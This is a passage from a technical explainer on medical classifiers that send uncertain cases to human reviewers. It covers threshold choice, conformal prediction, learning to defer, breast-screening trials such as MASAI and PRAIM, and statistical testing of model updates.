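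Outside the range from 1.2% to 50%, the test can't change the decision, so there is no reason to do it even when it's free. If the test has a cost or side effects, the range is narrower.

Clinicians can also estimate the two thresholds directly. In *Application of GRADE*, a panel writing guidelines on cow's milk allergy did this for patients who had not yet had a food challenge, in which they eat the suspected food under supervision. Each member gave the probability below which they would stop testing and rule the allergy out, and the probability above which they would start treatment. A further test is useful only if it is accurate enough to move a patient's probability past one of these thresholds.

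### Fitting two thresholds to data

The cost formulas require calibrated scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A medical team can likewise try many pairs of thresholds on labelled patients and keep the pair with the lowest total cost. If a fault had divided every score in the main example by 10, the team would find thresholds of 0.005 and 0.055 this way and send the same 360 patients to review. As with a single threshold, the team should test the chosen pair on other patients.

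Probabilities are especially unreliable when they come from few patients. Royer-Carenzi and colleagues studied 50 people who each had one to six yes-or-no tests for gum infection, using a maybe region from 0.45 to 0.55. One method estimated the tests' error rates and treated the estimates as exact, while another allowed for uncertainty in them. The two methods gave different results for only three people, all healthy. The first classified them as infected, and the second put them in the maybe region, which the researchers regard as a reason to repeat the test.

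Many clinics can review only a fixed number of patients. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* looks for the best pair of thresholds within such a limit. If all errors are equally bad, reviewing a patient with probability p prevents an expected loss of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. This is greatest at 0.5, so the paper recommends reviewing the cases closest to 0.5 when the aim is accuracy.

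That advice would be wrong for the clinic in the example. Its expected loss is the smaller of 9p and 1 − p, which is greatest at p = 0.10. If the clinic can review 60 patients, choosing those who score between 0.30 and 0.55 reduces its loss by 8 units, after counting the burden of the reviews. Choosing 60 at random from those who score between 0.10 and 0.30 reduces it by about 22.

The upper threshold also doesn't affect the result of the paper's main formula, which maximises the number of true positives that the classifier and the reviewers find together. A diseased patient who scores above the lower threshold counts as found whether the classifier or a reviewer identifies them. A team would have to include false alarms in the formula, which the paper allows, before using it to set both thresholds. The researchers tested their method on simulated scores with perfect calibration and a perfect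 reviewer, so the results don't show how well it would work in a clinic.

### Uncertainty zones inside a decision tree

Smits puts an uncertainty zone around each cut-off in a decision tree. If the cut-off for a blood value is 500 and the zone extends 50 either side, a patient with a value of 520 follows both branches, with a weight of 0.3 for the lower branch and 0.7 for the upper one. If the branches give risks of 2% and 15%, the patient's score is

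0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.11

The tree still gives an answer for this patient but flags it as uncertain.

Ideally, each zone would include the values at which the chance of an error exceeds the penalty for a "maybe" divided by the penalty for an error. That chance is hard to measure directly, so Smits tried five substitutes. One repeatedly resamples the training patients who reach a question, finds the best cut-off each time, and uses the spread of those cut-offs as the zone's width.

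On mammography data from 11,183 cases, this method flagged 10.8%. It was 99.15% accurate on the rest, compared with 98.44% for an ordinary tree on all cases. Smits's figures imply that about half of the new tree's errors were among the flagged cases, so the method flagged many of the difficult ones.

But only 2.3% of the cases were positive, so accuracy mostly reflects performance on the negative ones. The tree's F1, averaged equally over the positive and negative classes, was 0.764 on the cases it didn't flag, slightly below the ordinary tree's 0.775 on all cases. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the tree became better at classifying positive cases. With another way of setting the width, the tree flagged only 5.5% of cases and had an F1 of 0.789 on the rest.

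Results on smaller datasets were mixed. In a diabetes dataset of 768 people, the resampling method flagged 63.4%, and accuracy on the rest was 83.6%, while an ordinary tree was 73.8% accurate on everyone. Among 303 heart patients, the resampling method flagged 60.7%, but accuracy on the rest was only 71.0%, lower than the ordinary tree's 73.7%. Smits recommends using the method only with at least 500 patients.

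These zones measure doubt about where a cut-off should lie, rather than about whether a patient has the disease. Smits proves that with one of the five methods, the zones shrink towards nothing as the training data grow. Even when the cut-off is known precisely, a patient at the cut-off may still have a 50% chance of disease, so the clinic would still want a "maybe" for that patient after the zone had disappeared.

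### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, sets the "maybe" region from the error rates that a team will accept. The team first scores labelled patients whom it didn't use for training. To keep errors among diseased patients to 10%, it finds a score that at least 90% of the diseased patients in this group reach, with a small allowance for their number. For n diseased patients, the required number is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, which is 91 out of 100. "Diseased" is then a possible answer for any new patient with at least that score.

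The team does the same for healthy patients from the other direction. A new patient gets a yes or a no if only one answer is possible, and a maybe if both are. Other cut-offs may rule out both answers, in which case a person should look at that patient too.

In the main example, 92 of the 100 diseased patients score at least 0.05, and 854 of the 900 healthy ones score under 0.30. If the team can place cut-offs only at the edges of the score bands, the maybe region runs from 0.05 to 0.30 and contains 300 patients. The total cost is 253 units:

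8 × 9 + 46 × 1 + 300 × 0.45 = 253

This is slightly worse than the cost-based region's 245 units, because conformal prediction did not factor in the cost of each error or review.

The method works without calibrated scores. As long as new patients come from the same population as the labelled ones, the possible answers it gives will on average include the correct one for at least 90% of diseased patients and at least 90% of healthy ones. Definite answers can still be wrong more than 10% of the time. In the example, 46 of the 100 patients who get a yes are healthy. The guarantee also covers diseased and healthy patients only as whole groups, so the errors could be concentrated in a subgroup such as young women.

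### A maybe class for medical papers

Researchers who review the medical literature must pick out relevant papers from thousands of titles and abstracts. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) tested a classifier that labels each paper "include", "exclude" or "maybe". It uses "maybe" when the probabilities of "include" and "exclude" differ by less than 0.15, which means both fall between 0.425 and 0.575.

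Across eight reviews of drugs, 14.5% of all papers fell in this region, as did 21.1% of the relevant papers. A looser rule, equivalent to a region from about 0.32 to 0.68, flagged 42.2% of all papers and 53.1% of the relevant ones. A team could choose between the two rules based on how many papers its staff can read.

The scores were poorly calibrated, so placing the region around 0.5 did not single out papers with an even chance of being relevant. Only 7.8% of papers in the narrower region were relevant, compared with 5.3% of all papers. A reviewer who considers missing a relevant paper worse than reading an irrelevant one would also want the region to include lower scores.

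The classifier's second test for doubt compared a numerical summary of a paper's text with a summary based on similar papers. The classifier would have answered "maybe" if the two pointed in opposite directions, but they never did in 20,796 checks, so the test added nothing. Counting how often each rule flags a case would reveal a problem like this before anyone relied on the rule.

The researchers sent the maybe papers, along with the classifier's scores, to a language model instead of a person. The language model found 92% of relevant papers on average, compared with 91% without the classifier's help, a difference that could be due to chance. In another arrangement, the language model reassessed the papers it had marked as uncertain, about 22% of the total. It had the classifier's scores the second time but never changed its answer, so the second pass was no substitute for an independent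 review.

### Borderline patients and unfamiliar ones

A borderline patient resembles both diseased and healthy past patients, so the score is usually close to the threshold. An unfamiliar patient, who resembles neither group, can get any score, including a very confident one.

Suppose a classifier uses two blood markers, A and B, that normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the classifier calculates z = −4 + A + B. One patient has A = 2 and B = 2, which gives a score of 0.5 and falls in the maybe region. Another has A = 2 and B = −2. These values cancel out, so this patient gets a score of 0.018, the same as the average patient, and is classified as a definite no.

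Neither of the second patient's values is extreme, but the combination is very rare. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlation ρ into account, makes this visible:

distance = √((A² − 2ρAB + B²) / (1 − ρ²))

The distance is 2.1 for the first patient and 8.9 for the second. The two-threshold rule therefore sends the familiar patient to an expert and lets the unfamiliar one through. To catch the second patient, the team needs a separate rule, such as sending an expert every patient whose distance is greater than that of 99% of the training patients, whatever the patient's score. Even this rule can miss patients who differ from the training group in ways the features don't include.

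Borderline and unfamiliar patients also need different follow-up. Another test may settle a borderline case. For an unfamiliar patient, the classifier may be wrong even with the new result, so a clinician should make the decision and the team should collect labels for similar patients.

The cases a model marks as "maybe" may also differ from those doctors consider borderline. *Exploring Medical Data Classification with Three-Way Decision Trees* (Campagner, Cabitza and Ciucci, 2019) used data from 462 joint-replacement patients in Milan to predict whether their mental health would be better or worse six months after surgery. In one test, the researchers labelled 115 patients as undecided because their scores on a health questionnaire had changed by no more than 6.24 points. The decision tree, trained on labels of this kind, answered "undecided" no more often for these patients (13 of 115,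 or 11%) than for those whose scores had changed more (47 of 347, or 14%).

### Reporting results with a maybe region

Leaving the maybe cases out of the results can make a classifier look much better than it is. With a maybe region from 0.05 to 0.55, the classifier in the main example classifies 640 cases and gets 621 right, an accuracy of 97.0%. With a single threshold of 0.10, its accuracy on all 1,000 patients is 81.2%. The single threshold gives the same answers for those 640 patients, so the whole improvement comes from leaving out the difficult cases.

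The clinic could raise the figure further by also sending the 40 patients with the highest scores to review. The classifier would then handle only the 600 patients who scored under 0.05 and label them all negative. It would be right 98.7% of the time but detect no disease.

Accuracy should therefore always appear with coverage, preferably for several widths of the region. In the example, reviewing only patients between 0.10 and 0.30 gives 92.4% accuracy at 85% coverage. Extending the region down to 0.05 gives 92.3% at 70%. The extra 150 reviews give experts a chance to find 11 more diseased patients, a benefit that sensitivity and specificity would show but these two figures do not.

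Parmigiani's fuzzy ROC puts limits on both measures by imagining two people who handle the maybe cases. An oracle gets every one right, and a saboteur gets every one wrong. For the region from 0.05 to 0.55, the results are:

| Treatment of the 360 maybe cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 78.4% | 98.2% |
| All wrong (saboteur) | 29.0% | 65.8% |
| All right (oracle) | 92.0% | 98.8% |
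| No maybe region, threshold at 0.10 | 81.0% | 81.2% |

Even the oracle can't raise sensitivity above 92%, because eight diseased patients score under 0.05 and never reach a reviewer. The oracle's and the saboteur's results differ widely, so the outcome depends heavily on the review. Parmigiani suggests using the reviewers' accuracy, where it is known, to narrow the limits.

To draw the full graph, the user sets a maximum share of undecided cases. The software then widens a zone around each possible threshold, keeps the zone that gives the highest AUC on the decided cases, and plots the oracle's and saboteur's results for it. Parmigiani tried this with a gene whose activity helps predict how successfully surgeons can remove an ovarian tumour. With up to 20% of cases undecided, the oracle came close to 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which isn't possible with the gene alone. The saboteur's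 results were close to chance.

Rahgozar and Mortezaagha leave maybe papers out of their definition of recall, also called sensitivity. This shouldn't affect their main results, because the language model had to include or exclude every paper. But applying this definition to the classifier alone would ignore the 21.1% of relevant papers in the maybe class.

Campagner and colleagues published enough detail to calculate the limits for another of their tests, which classified patients' outcomes as worse or not worse. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the shares classified correctly in the two groups. It was 0.72 when the tree classified every patient and 0.82 when it left half of them undecided and the researchers counted only the rest. With the undecided patients included, balanced accuracy would be between 0.46, if later assessments were all wrong, and 0.91, if they were all right.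 Tossing a coin for each undecided patient would give about 0.68. To reach 0.72, the later assessments would have to be right for about 58% of the undecided patients in each group.

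## Sending uncertain cases to a person

A maybe region helps only if the reviewers get its cases right, and cases that a classifier finds difficult may be difficult for people too. In the main example, 360 patients score between 0.05 and 0.55, of whom 63 are diseased and 297 are healthy. With perfect reviewers, sending them all to review lowered the total cost from 340 units to 245. Suppose instead that the reviewers recognise 80% of the diseased patients and clear 90% of the healthy ones. On average they miss 12.6 diseased patients, at 9 units each, and order 29.7 needless work-ups, at 1 unit each:

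245 + 12.6 × 9 + 29.7 × 1 = 388

The clinic would do better to drop the reviews and go back to the single threshold of 0.10. If the reviewers are equally accurate on diseased and healthy patients, the reviews are worthwhile only when that accuracy is above about 89%.

Even free reviews would help in some score bands and do harm in others. Among the 60 patients who score between 0.30 and 0.55, these reviewers would miss five of the 25 who are diseased, which costs 45 units, while flagging all 60 without a review costs only 35. Between 0.05 and 0.10, free reviews by the same people would cut the cost from 99 units to 34. A good routing rule therefore has to estimate how well both the reviewers and the classifier will do on each kind of patient.

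### Training the classifier and the routing rule together

Learning to defer is a method of training a classifier to make both estimates. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out a version that needs three things for each past patient: the data, the correct diagnosis and the expert's answer. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the model has three outputs, "yes", "no" and "defer", which add up to 1. It chooses the largest. Training minimises the sum, over all past patients, of

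−log(output for the correct diagnosis) − e × log(output for "defer")

where e is 1 if the expert was right about that patient and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, the model can improve only by raising the output for the correct diagnosis. When the expert was right, raising "defer" helps too.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the three outputs end up in proportion to the probability of disease, the probability of no disease and the probability that the expert is right. Take a patient with a 70% probability of disease, and suppose that experts are right about 90% of such patients. Dividing 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by their total of 1.9 gives

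yes: 0.37, no: 0.16, defer: 0.47

so the patient goes to the expert. If experts are right about only 60% of such patients, the outputs are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model says yes.

A rule based on the model's uncertainty alone would treat these two patients identically, because it uses only the 70%. Such a rule can send experts cases on which they can only guess, and leave the model to decide cases the experts would easily get right. The basic formula counts all errors equally, but the paper also gives a version that weights each kind of error and the expert's time separately. A clinic could enter 9 units for a miss and 0.45 for a review.

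A simpler approach is to train one model to diagnose and another to predict when the expert will be right, then defer to the expert when the second model's confidence is higher. Training them together helps most when the classifier is simple or data are scarce, because the classifier doesn't have to fit the patients whom the expert will handle and can fit the others better. In 200 simulated datasets with straight boundaries, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average. It had this advantage only when the classifier's training ignored the cases that the expert got right; the two approaches did equally well when those cases kept some weight.

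The medical test used real chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist, who was always right when the image showed a tube or another support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. For five findings, joint training raised the best combined AUC of the model and radiologist by 0.016 to 0.043 compared with separate training. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong pattern in an expert's accuracy, but the test didn't measure whether any hospital's own radiologists have such a pattern.

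Recording an expert's answer for every past patient is expensive. In a test on everyday photographs, Mozannar and Sontag used human answers for only 5,000 of 55,000 training images and used another model to predict people's errors on the rest. With joint training, the combined accuracy of people and model was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% with separate training. But the jointly trained model handed over 48% of the images to people, compared with about 21% for the separately trained one, so the gain required more than twice as much human work.

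### Deferral with other classifiers

Support vector machines can also be trained to leave some patients to people. In *Classification Under Human Assistance* (2021), De and colleagues look for the division of patients that gives the lowest total of the classifier's shortfalls on the patients it keeps and the human errors on the rest. There are too many possible divisions to check, so their algorithm adds patients to the human group one at a time. The classifier's boundary then has to fit only the patients who remain. A further rule assigns new patients based on whether they resemble those in the human group.

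A hospital usually can't retrain a classifier it has bought, but CoDoC, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, doesn't require retraining. It compares the model's past scores with clinicians' past decisions and the true outcomes to learn at which scores the clinicians were more reliable, and it sends cases with those scores to a clinician. On stored data from UK breast screening, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Because CoDoC uses only the score, it treats two patients with the same score alike, even if a clinician would get one right and the other wrong.

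More recent research deals with several experts who differ in skill and cost. One design gives the model a separate "defer" output for each expert, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) looks for alternatives. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) adds a limit on spending, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers settings where the available experts change over time, as on a hospital rota.

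### Reviewing uncertain parts of a sleep recording

Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, tested routing by uncertainty with a real reviewer. Their program divided a night's brain-wave recording into segments of 30 seconds and gave each a probability for five stages: waking, REM sleep and three depths of non-REM sleep. It measured uncertainty as entropy:

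entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₅ log₂ p₅)

Entropy is 0 when the program gives one sleep stage a probability of 100%, and 1 when it gives two stages 50% each. The researchers sent every segment with entropy above 1 to a sleep technician. These segments made up between 18% and 81% of the recording, depending on the night. The technician could also see breathing, blood oxygen and other signals that the program didn't use.

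The abstract gives an average improvement of 0.28 in κ, the measure of agreement beyond chance, over 20 nights. That figure corresponds to replacing every flagged segment with the correct answer. The paper's results for each night show how the technician did:

| Method | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.55 |
| Technician reviews all flagged segments | 0.54 |
| Technician reviews only clinically important ones | 0.64 |
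| Correct answer replaces all flagged segments | 0.83 |

Reviewing every flagged segment improved the scores for 11 nights, worsened seven and left two unchanged. The score for one night, from a patient with severe sleep apnoea, fell from 0.55 to 0.15, and without that night the average would have risen slightly. The result for clinically important segments is more encouraging, but the paper describes these segments partly by their true stage, which a clinic wouldn't know in advance.

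Kang and colleagues note that human scorers often disagree, especially about the border between waking and light sleep. The reference answers also came from human scoring, so some of the technician's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable alternatives. Entropy predicted errors poorly for N1, the lightest stage of sleep, where the program's correct answers had a higher average entropy (1.32) than its wrong ones (1.11).

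### MASAI: one reader or two

Breast screening provides much larger studies. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard or a procedure in which a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest, so the program never assessed a mammogram alone.

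In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues give the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 306 of whom had no score.

| Score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

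The extra readings therefore went to the 7% of women among whom radiologists found 85% of the cancers. This maybe region is at the top of the scale, unlike the one in the main example, because a radiologist must decide whether to recall even the women with the highest scores.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports cancer detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

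| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings. The interval-cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the trial met its target. It did not establish a reduction in interval cancers (p = 0.41), although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases".

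The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because an extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity even if it would never have become an interval cancer. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds could help distinguish these possibilities.

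### PRAIM: two thresholds in everyday use

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, which used a program closer to a classifier with a maybe region. The program came from the company Vara, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper. It tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared one of the most suspicious, it displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area. It left the images in between untagged. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the program.

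Among 461,818 women, the estimated detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 when at least one radiologist used the program and 5.7 when neither did. Recalls were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The study wasn't randomised, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups. Some radiologists used the program for mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the adjustment accounts for more than half of the final difference. The researchers tested it in several ways and got similar results.

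In the group with AI support, the alert appeared for 2,233 women whom a radiologist had first cleared. Radiologists accepted the alert for 1,077 of them, and 204 of those 1,077 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The outcomes of the rejected alerts were not yet known, and the paper has no interval-cancer results.

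The program tagged 154,891 mammograms in this group as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women anyway and found 20 cancers, or one for every 94 false alarms. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read those mammograms, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, with 15% fewer recalls.

A Spanish trial, AITIC, tested such a rule. According to the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency, each of 31,301 women had her mammogram assessed both by standard double reading and by a strategy that used the program. In the second strategy, the program cleared low-risk images by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help, which reduced their workload by 63.6%. This strategy found over 15% more cancers and led to about 14% more recalls, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening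 workload in real-world setting*. The standard reading gave women in the trial a safety net that they would lose if a hospital adopted the second strategy alone.

### What the screening studies cannot separate

None of these studies measured the effect of routing by itself. In MASAI, radiologists saw the score for every mammogram and marks on suspicious areas for scores of 8 and above. They also had instructions to recall nearly all women in the top 1%. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more cautious about high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. The extra cancers may therefore have been found because of the marks, the scores, the instructions or the second reader. To isolate the effect of routing, a trial would need another group in which the score determined the number of readers but stayed hidden from them.

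The GEMINI study in the UK comes closer to this (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). The usual radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the program's result. If they cleared a woman the program had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram. Any cancer found then was detected because of this extra review, though the senior readers also saw the program's marks.

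The screening trials also don't test learning to defer. Their programs route women by estimated risk of cancer, without predicting whether a second radiologist will succeed where the first fails. MASAI used a single reading centre and one make of X-ray machine, and radiologists reading alone had more than two years' experience. A hospital with less experienced readers could get a different result from the same rule.

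### Confident mistakes and hidden cancers

A rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person can't catch errors the model makes with high confidence. In Mozannar and Sontag's X-ray test, a method that deferred the least certain images never deferred one that the model had classified as negative. The findings were uncommon, so the model's confidence in its negative predictions was very high, and none of the findings it missed were sent to a person.

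Something similar can happen with interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography program on Norwegian data. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version got better at singling out the cancers radiologists already find, giving 93.5% of them the top score, but did not improve on the interval cancers they miss, at 44.5%.

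A second radiologist might not have found many of those cancers either. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists to re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. In 82 cases (69%), the radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Women like these need a different test, such as MRI. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, a program selected high-risk women from those with negative mammograms. In *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, Hall (2026) reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI scan.

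When disease is very rare among the cases that a program clears, spot checks are a weak safeguard. The 20 cancers among the mammograms tagged normal in PRAIM amount to about one in 7,700. A random check of 1,000 of those mammograms would have had a 12% chance of including any of the cancers. Linking the cleared cases to a cancer registry takes longer, but it covers every case and can reveal cancers that no reader saw.

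The number of missed cancers can also rise steeply as a clinic leaves more cases unread. In an older simulation, described in AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, leaving the lowest-scoring 60% of cases unread missed none of the cancers that radiologists had found. Leaving 70% unread missed 0.3% of them, and leaving 80% unread missed 2.6%.

### Too many cases for the reviewers

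Easy cases are quicker to read, so removing them reduces reading time by less than their share of the caseload. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. Mammograms tagged as normal made up 59% of those in the group with AI support but only about 46% of the reading time. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the number of mammograms removed would leave the remaining radiologists short of time.

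Rushed reviewers can make enough mistakes to cancel the benefit of review. In the main example, reviewers who are 92% accurate on both diseased and healthy patients bring the total cost to 314 units, 26 fewer than with the single threshold. If a growing queue lowers their accuracy to 86%, the total cost is 366 units, 26 more than with the single threshold. The queue can grow even if the classifier doesn't change. In Scotland, an update to the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women above the recall threshold, which would have lengthened the queue.

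A clinic should therefore decide in advance what to do when reviewers fall behind. It is safer to narrow the review region from the end where review helps least, which is the upper end in the main example, than to let cases wait in order of arrival.

### A routing rule trained on other doctors

A deferral rule learned from one group of doctors may be wrong for another. Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% probability of disease and defers to an expert because experts are right about 90% of such patients. If the hospital replaces the experts with trainees who are right about 60%, the model will still defer, even though its own answer is now more likely to be right. Combining the records of several doctors causes a milder version of this problem, because the rule then fits their average accuracy, which may differ from that of the doctor on duty.

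Routing can also treat groups of patients unequally even when the reviewers are fair. Mozannar and Sontag found an example in software that flags offensive tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. They then added a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet, and routed tweets by comparing the reviewer's confidence with the classifier's. This widened the gap to 45 points. A hospital would have to check error rates by group for the whole system, since checking the classifier and the doctors separately could miss such a gap.

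Once the rule is in use, doctors mainly review the cases it sends them. The hospital then stops learning how well doctors would do on the other cases, so it can't tell whether the model should still handle them. Sending a small random share of all cases to doctors, whatever the model's outputs, would keep this information up to date.

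## Testing a change before and after it goes live

New labels, an edited risk curve or a different threshold can appear to improve a classifier when they haven't. The latest test patients may have been easier to classify, or the team may have tried many changes and kept the one that scored best by chance. In the example with 1,000 patients, the classifier finds 81 of the 100 diseased patients at a threshold of 0.10. Suppose an expert corrects some labels, the team retrains the model, and the new version finds 86 of the same 100. Finding five more patients is only weak evidence that the classifier has improved.

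### Seven patients gained and two lost

The new version finds seven patients whom the old one missed and misses two whom the old one found. The other 91 get the same answer from both versions, so only nine patients provide evidence about which is better. If the change made no real difference, each of the nine would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. There are 36 ways to get seven gains out of nine, nine ways to get eight, and one way to get nine. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction too, the chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to two is

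p = 2 × (36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 0.18

This is the exact McNemar test. A change with no effect would produce a result like this about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of about 11.

A larger study could settle the question. If s is the share of diseased patients whose answer changes and d is the net gain, the number of diseased patients needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is roughly

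n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d²

With s = 0.09 and d = 0.05, this gives 280 diseased patients, and the exact test needs slightly more, about 300. At a prevalence of 10%, the team would have to follow about 3,000 patients, or find 300 diseased ones in stored records. The study would need about 1,200 diseased patients for a smaller gain, where in every 100 the new version detected four that the old one missed and missed two that the old one detected.

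Running both versions on the same patients keeps these numbers manageable. If the team tested each version on a different group, it would need about 860 diseased patients per group to confirm the same rise from 81% to 86%.

The comparison should also cover healthy patients. If the new version flags 40 whom the old one cleared and clears 25 whom the old one flagged, false alarms rise from 169 to 184. With each miss counted as nine false alarms, the weighted error total falls from 340 to 310, so the change looks worthwhile if the gain in sensitivity is real.

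### Test patients that nobody has tuned on

The calculation is meaningful only if the team hasn't used the test patients to develop the change. In the December 2024 version of its guidance on planned changes, the FDA calls this sequestration, meaning that developers have no access to the test data while they build the new version. It also asks manufacturers who will reuse test data how they will limit what they learn from the results. A useless change can still pass a significance test by luck. If a team tests 20 useless and unrelated changes, each with a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

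The outcomes should also come from a source other than the expert who made the change. Suppose a radiologist mistakes a harmless kind of scar for disease, and 45 of the 900 healthy patients have one. The old model flags none of them. After training on the radiologist's labels, the new model flags all 45 and is otherwise unchanged. If the same radiologist labels the test set, those 45 patients are counted as diseased, bringing the total to 145, and sensitivity seems to rise from 56% to 87%. Biopsies would show that sensitivity was still 81% and that the new model had added 45 false alarms.

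Biopsies, cancer registries and later follow-up are usually better sources of reference answers than one expert's opinion. Where clinicians must supply the answers, a separate group can do so without seeing the model's output. The FDA asks how many clinicians took part, what data they saw and how they settled disagreements. It also asks whether mistakes in the reference answers are likely to coincide with the model's mistakes, as they do for the scars.

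When experts clean the test data, the old model needs a new score on the cleaned version, as the HACHI team's brain-injury model did.

### Comparing the change with cheaper ones

Even a real improvement may not justify the expert's time. In the example, the team could find 86 diseased patients with the old model by lowering its threshold. Between 0.10 and 0.05, each extra case found adds about 12.6 false alarms, so finding five more would raise the total from 169 to about 232. The retrained version finds 86 with 184 false alarms, so the expert's corrections improved the ranking and avoided about 48 false alarms. If the retrained version had produced 232 or more, the team could have done at least as well by lowering the old model's threshold.

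Other comparisons help to identify what caused an improvement:

| Compare the new version with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| The old model on the same patients | The overall effect of the change |
| The old model at a threshold that gives equal sensitivity | Any improvement in ranking |
| A model retrained on the same records without the corrections | The effect of the expert's corrections, apart from newer data |
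| A model trained on as many labels for randomly chosen patients | The benefit of the method that chose which patients to label |

Training a neural network twice on the same data can produce two different models. By training each version several times, a team can check whether the versions differ from each other more than repeated runs of the same version do.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can miss a gradual decline. If a hospital accepts any update that lowers sensitivity by no more than 2 percentage points, five updates could each pass and together reduce sensitivity from 81% to 71%. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous one and the original, which would reveal the decline.

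Such a margin is often the right test for a measure that the team isn't trying to improve. If an expert's change is meant to reduce false alarms, the team needs evidence that sensitivity hasn't fallen by more than an agreed amount, but doesn't need to show that it has risen. The margin is a clinical judgement, so the team should set it before anyone sees the results.

### Subgroups and sites

An overall gain can hide a loss in one group. Suppose 12 of the 100 diseased patients are under 40, including both patients whom the old version detected but the new one misses. If the new version detects no additional patients under 40, sensitivity in that group falls from, say, 10 out of 12 to 8 out of 12, while overall sensitivity rises.

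Two losses are too few for a statistical conclusion (p = 0.5), but a clinician can read both records and look for a common cause. Even if the new version had lost none of the 12, the true loss rate among young patients could be as high as 22%. A team that cares about a particular group therefore has to test enough diseased patients from that group, because testing more patients overall may add only a few of them.

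The same applies to hospitals and equipment. The FDA asks manufacturers which patient groups and imaging methods carry a high risk, and how many sites the test data come from. Listing each site's results, with the number of diseased patients beside every percentage, shows readers which percentages are reliable.

### Running silently on new patients

Testing on stored records can't reveal every problem. In the live system, a blood result may arrive in different units, or an hour too late for the model to use. In silent running, the new version scores real patients as they come in, but nobody treating them sees its scores, and the old version continues to guide care.

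Silent running quickly shows how many patients the new version would flag and whether its scores shift when someone updates a scanner. Comparing the two versions takes longer because the team has to wait for outcomes. At 1,000 patients a month, the clinic in the example would need about three months to see 300 diseased patients.

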